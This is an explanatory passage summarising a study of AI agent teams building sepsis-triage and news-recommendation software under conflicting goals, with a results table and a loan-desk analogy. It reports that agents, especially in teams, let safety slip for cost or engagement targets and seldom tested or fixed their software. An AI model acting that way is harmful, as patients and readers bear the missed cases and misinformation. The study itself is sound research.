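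In the main test, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

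A second test required a news recommender that avoided misinformation and attracted many views, goals that also conflicted. Its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.124 |
| Team with a group chat | 0.125 (not significant) | 0.043 |
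| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 0.152 | 0.053 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 0.318 | 0.085 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points, which more than made up for the team's disadvantage. The gain ranged from 79 points for Mythos Preview to none for Opus 4.1. On the news task, a lead alone made no clear difference.

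Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell by 84%, from 0.241 to 0.039. The researchers randomly assigned the single-agent and team arrangements but only observed the behaviours, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

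The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the authority to change any file, no matter who had written it. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap.

These were AI agents, so the numbers do not carry over to a lender's staff, but the loan desk has a similar weakness. The agent fetched a payslip, the model scored the application and the officer applied the rule, but nobody had the job of checking that the income figure was current. The lender could give that job to one person with the power to change the checklist, the agent's instructions and the officer's screen.
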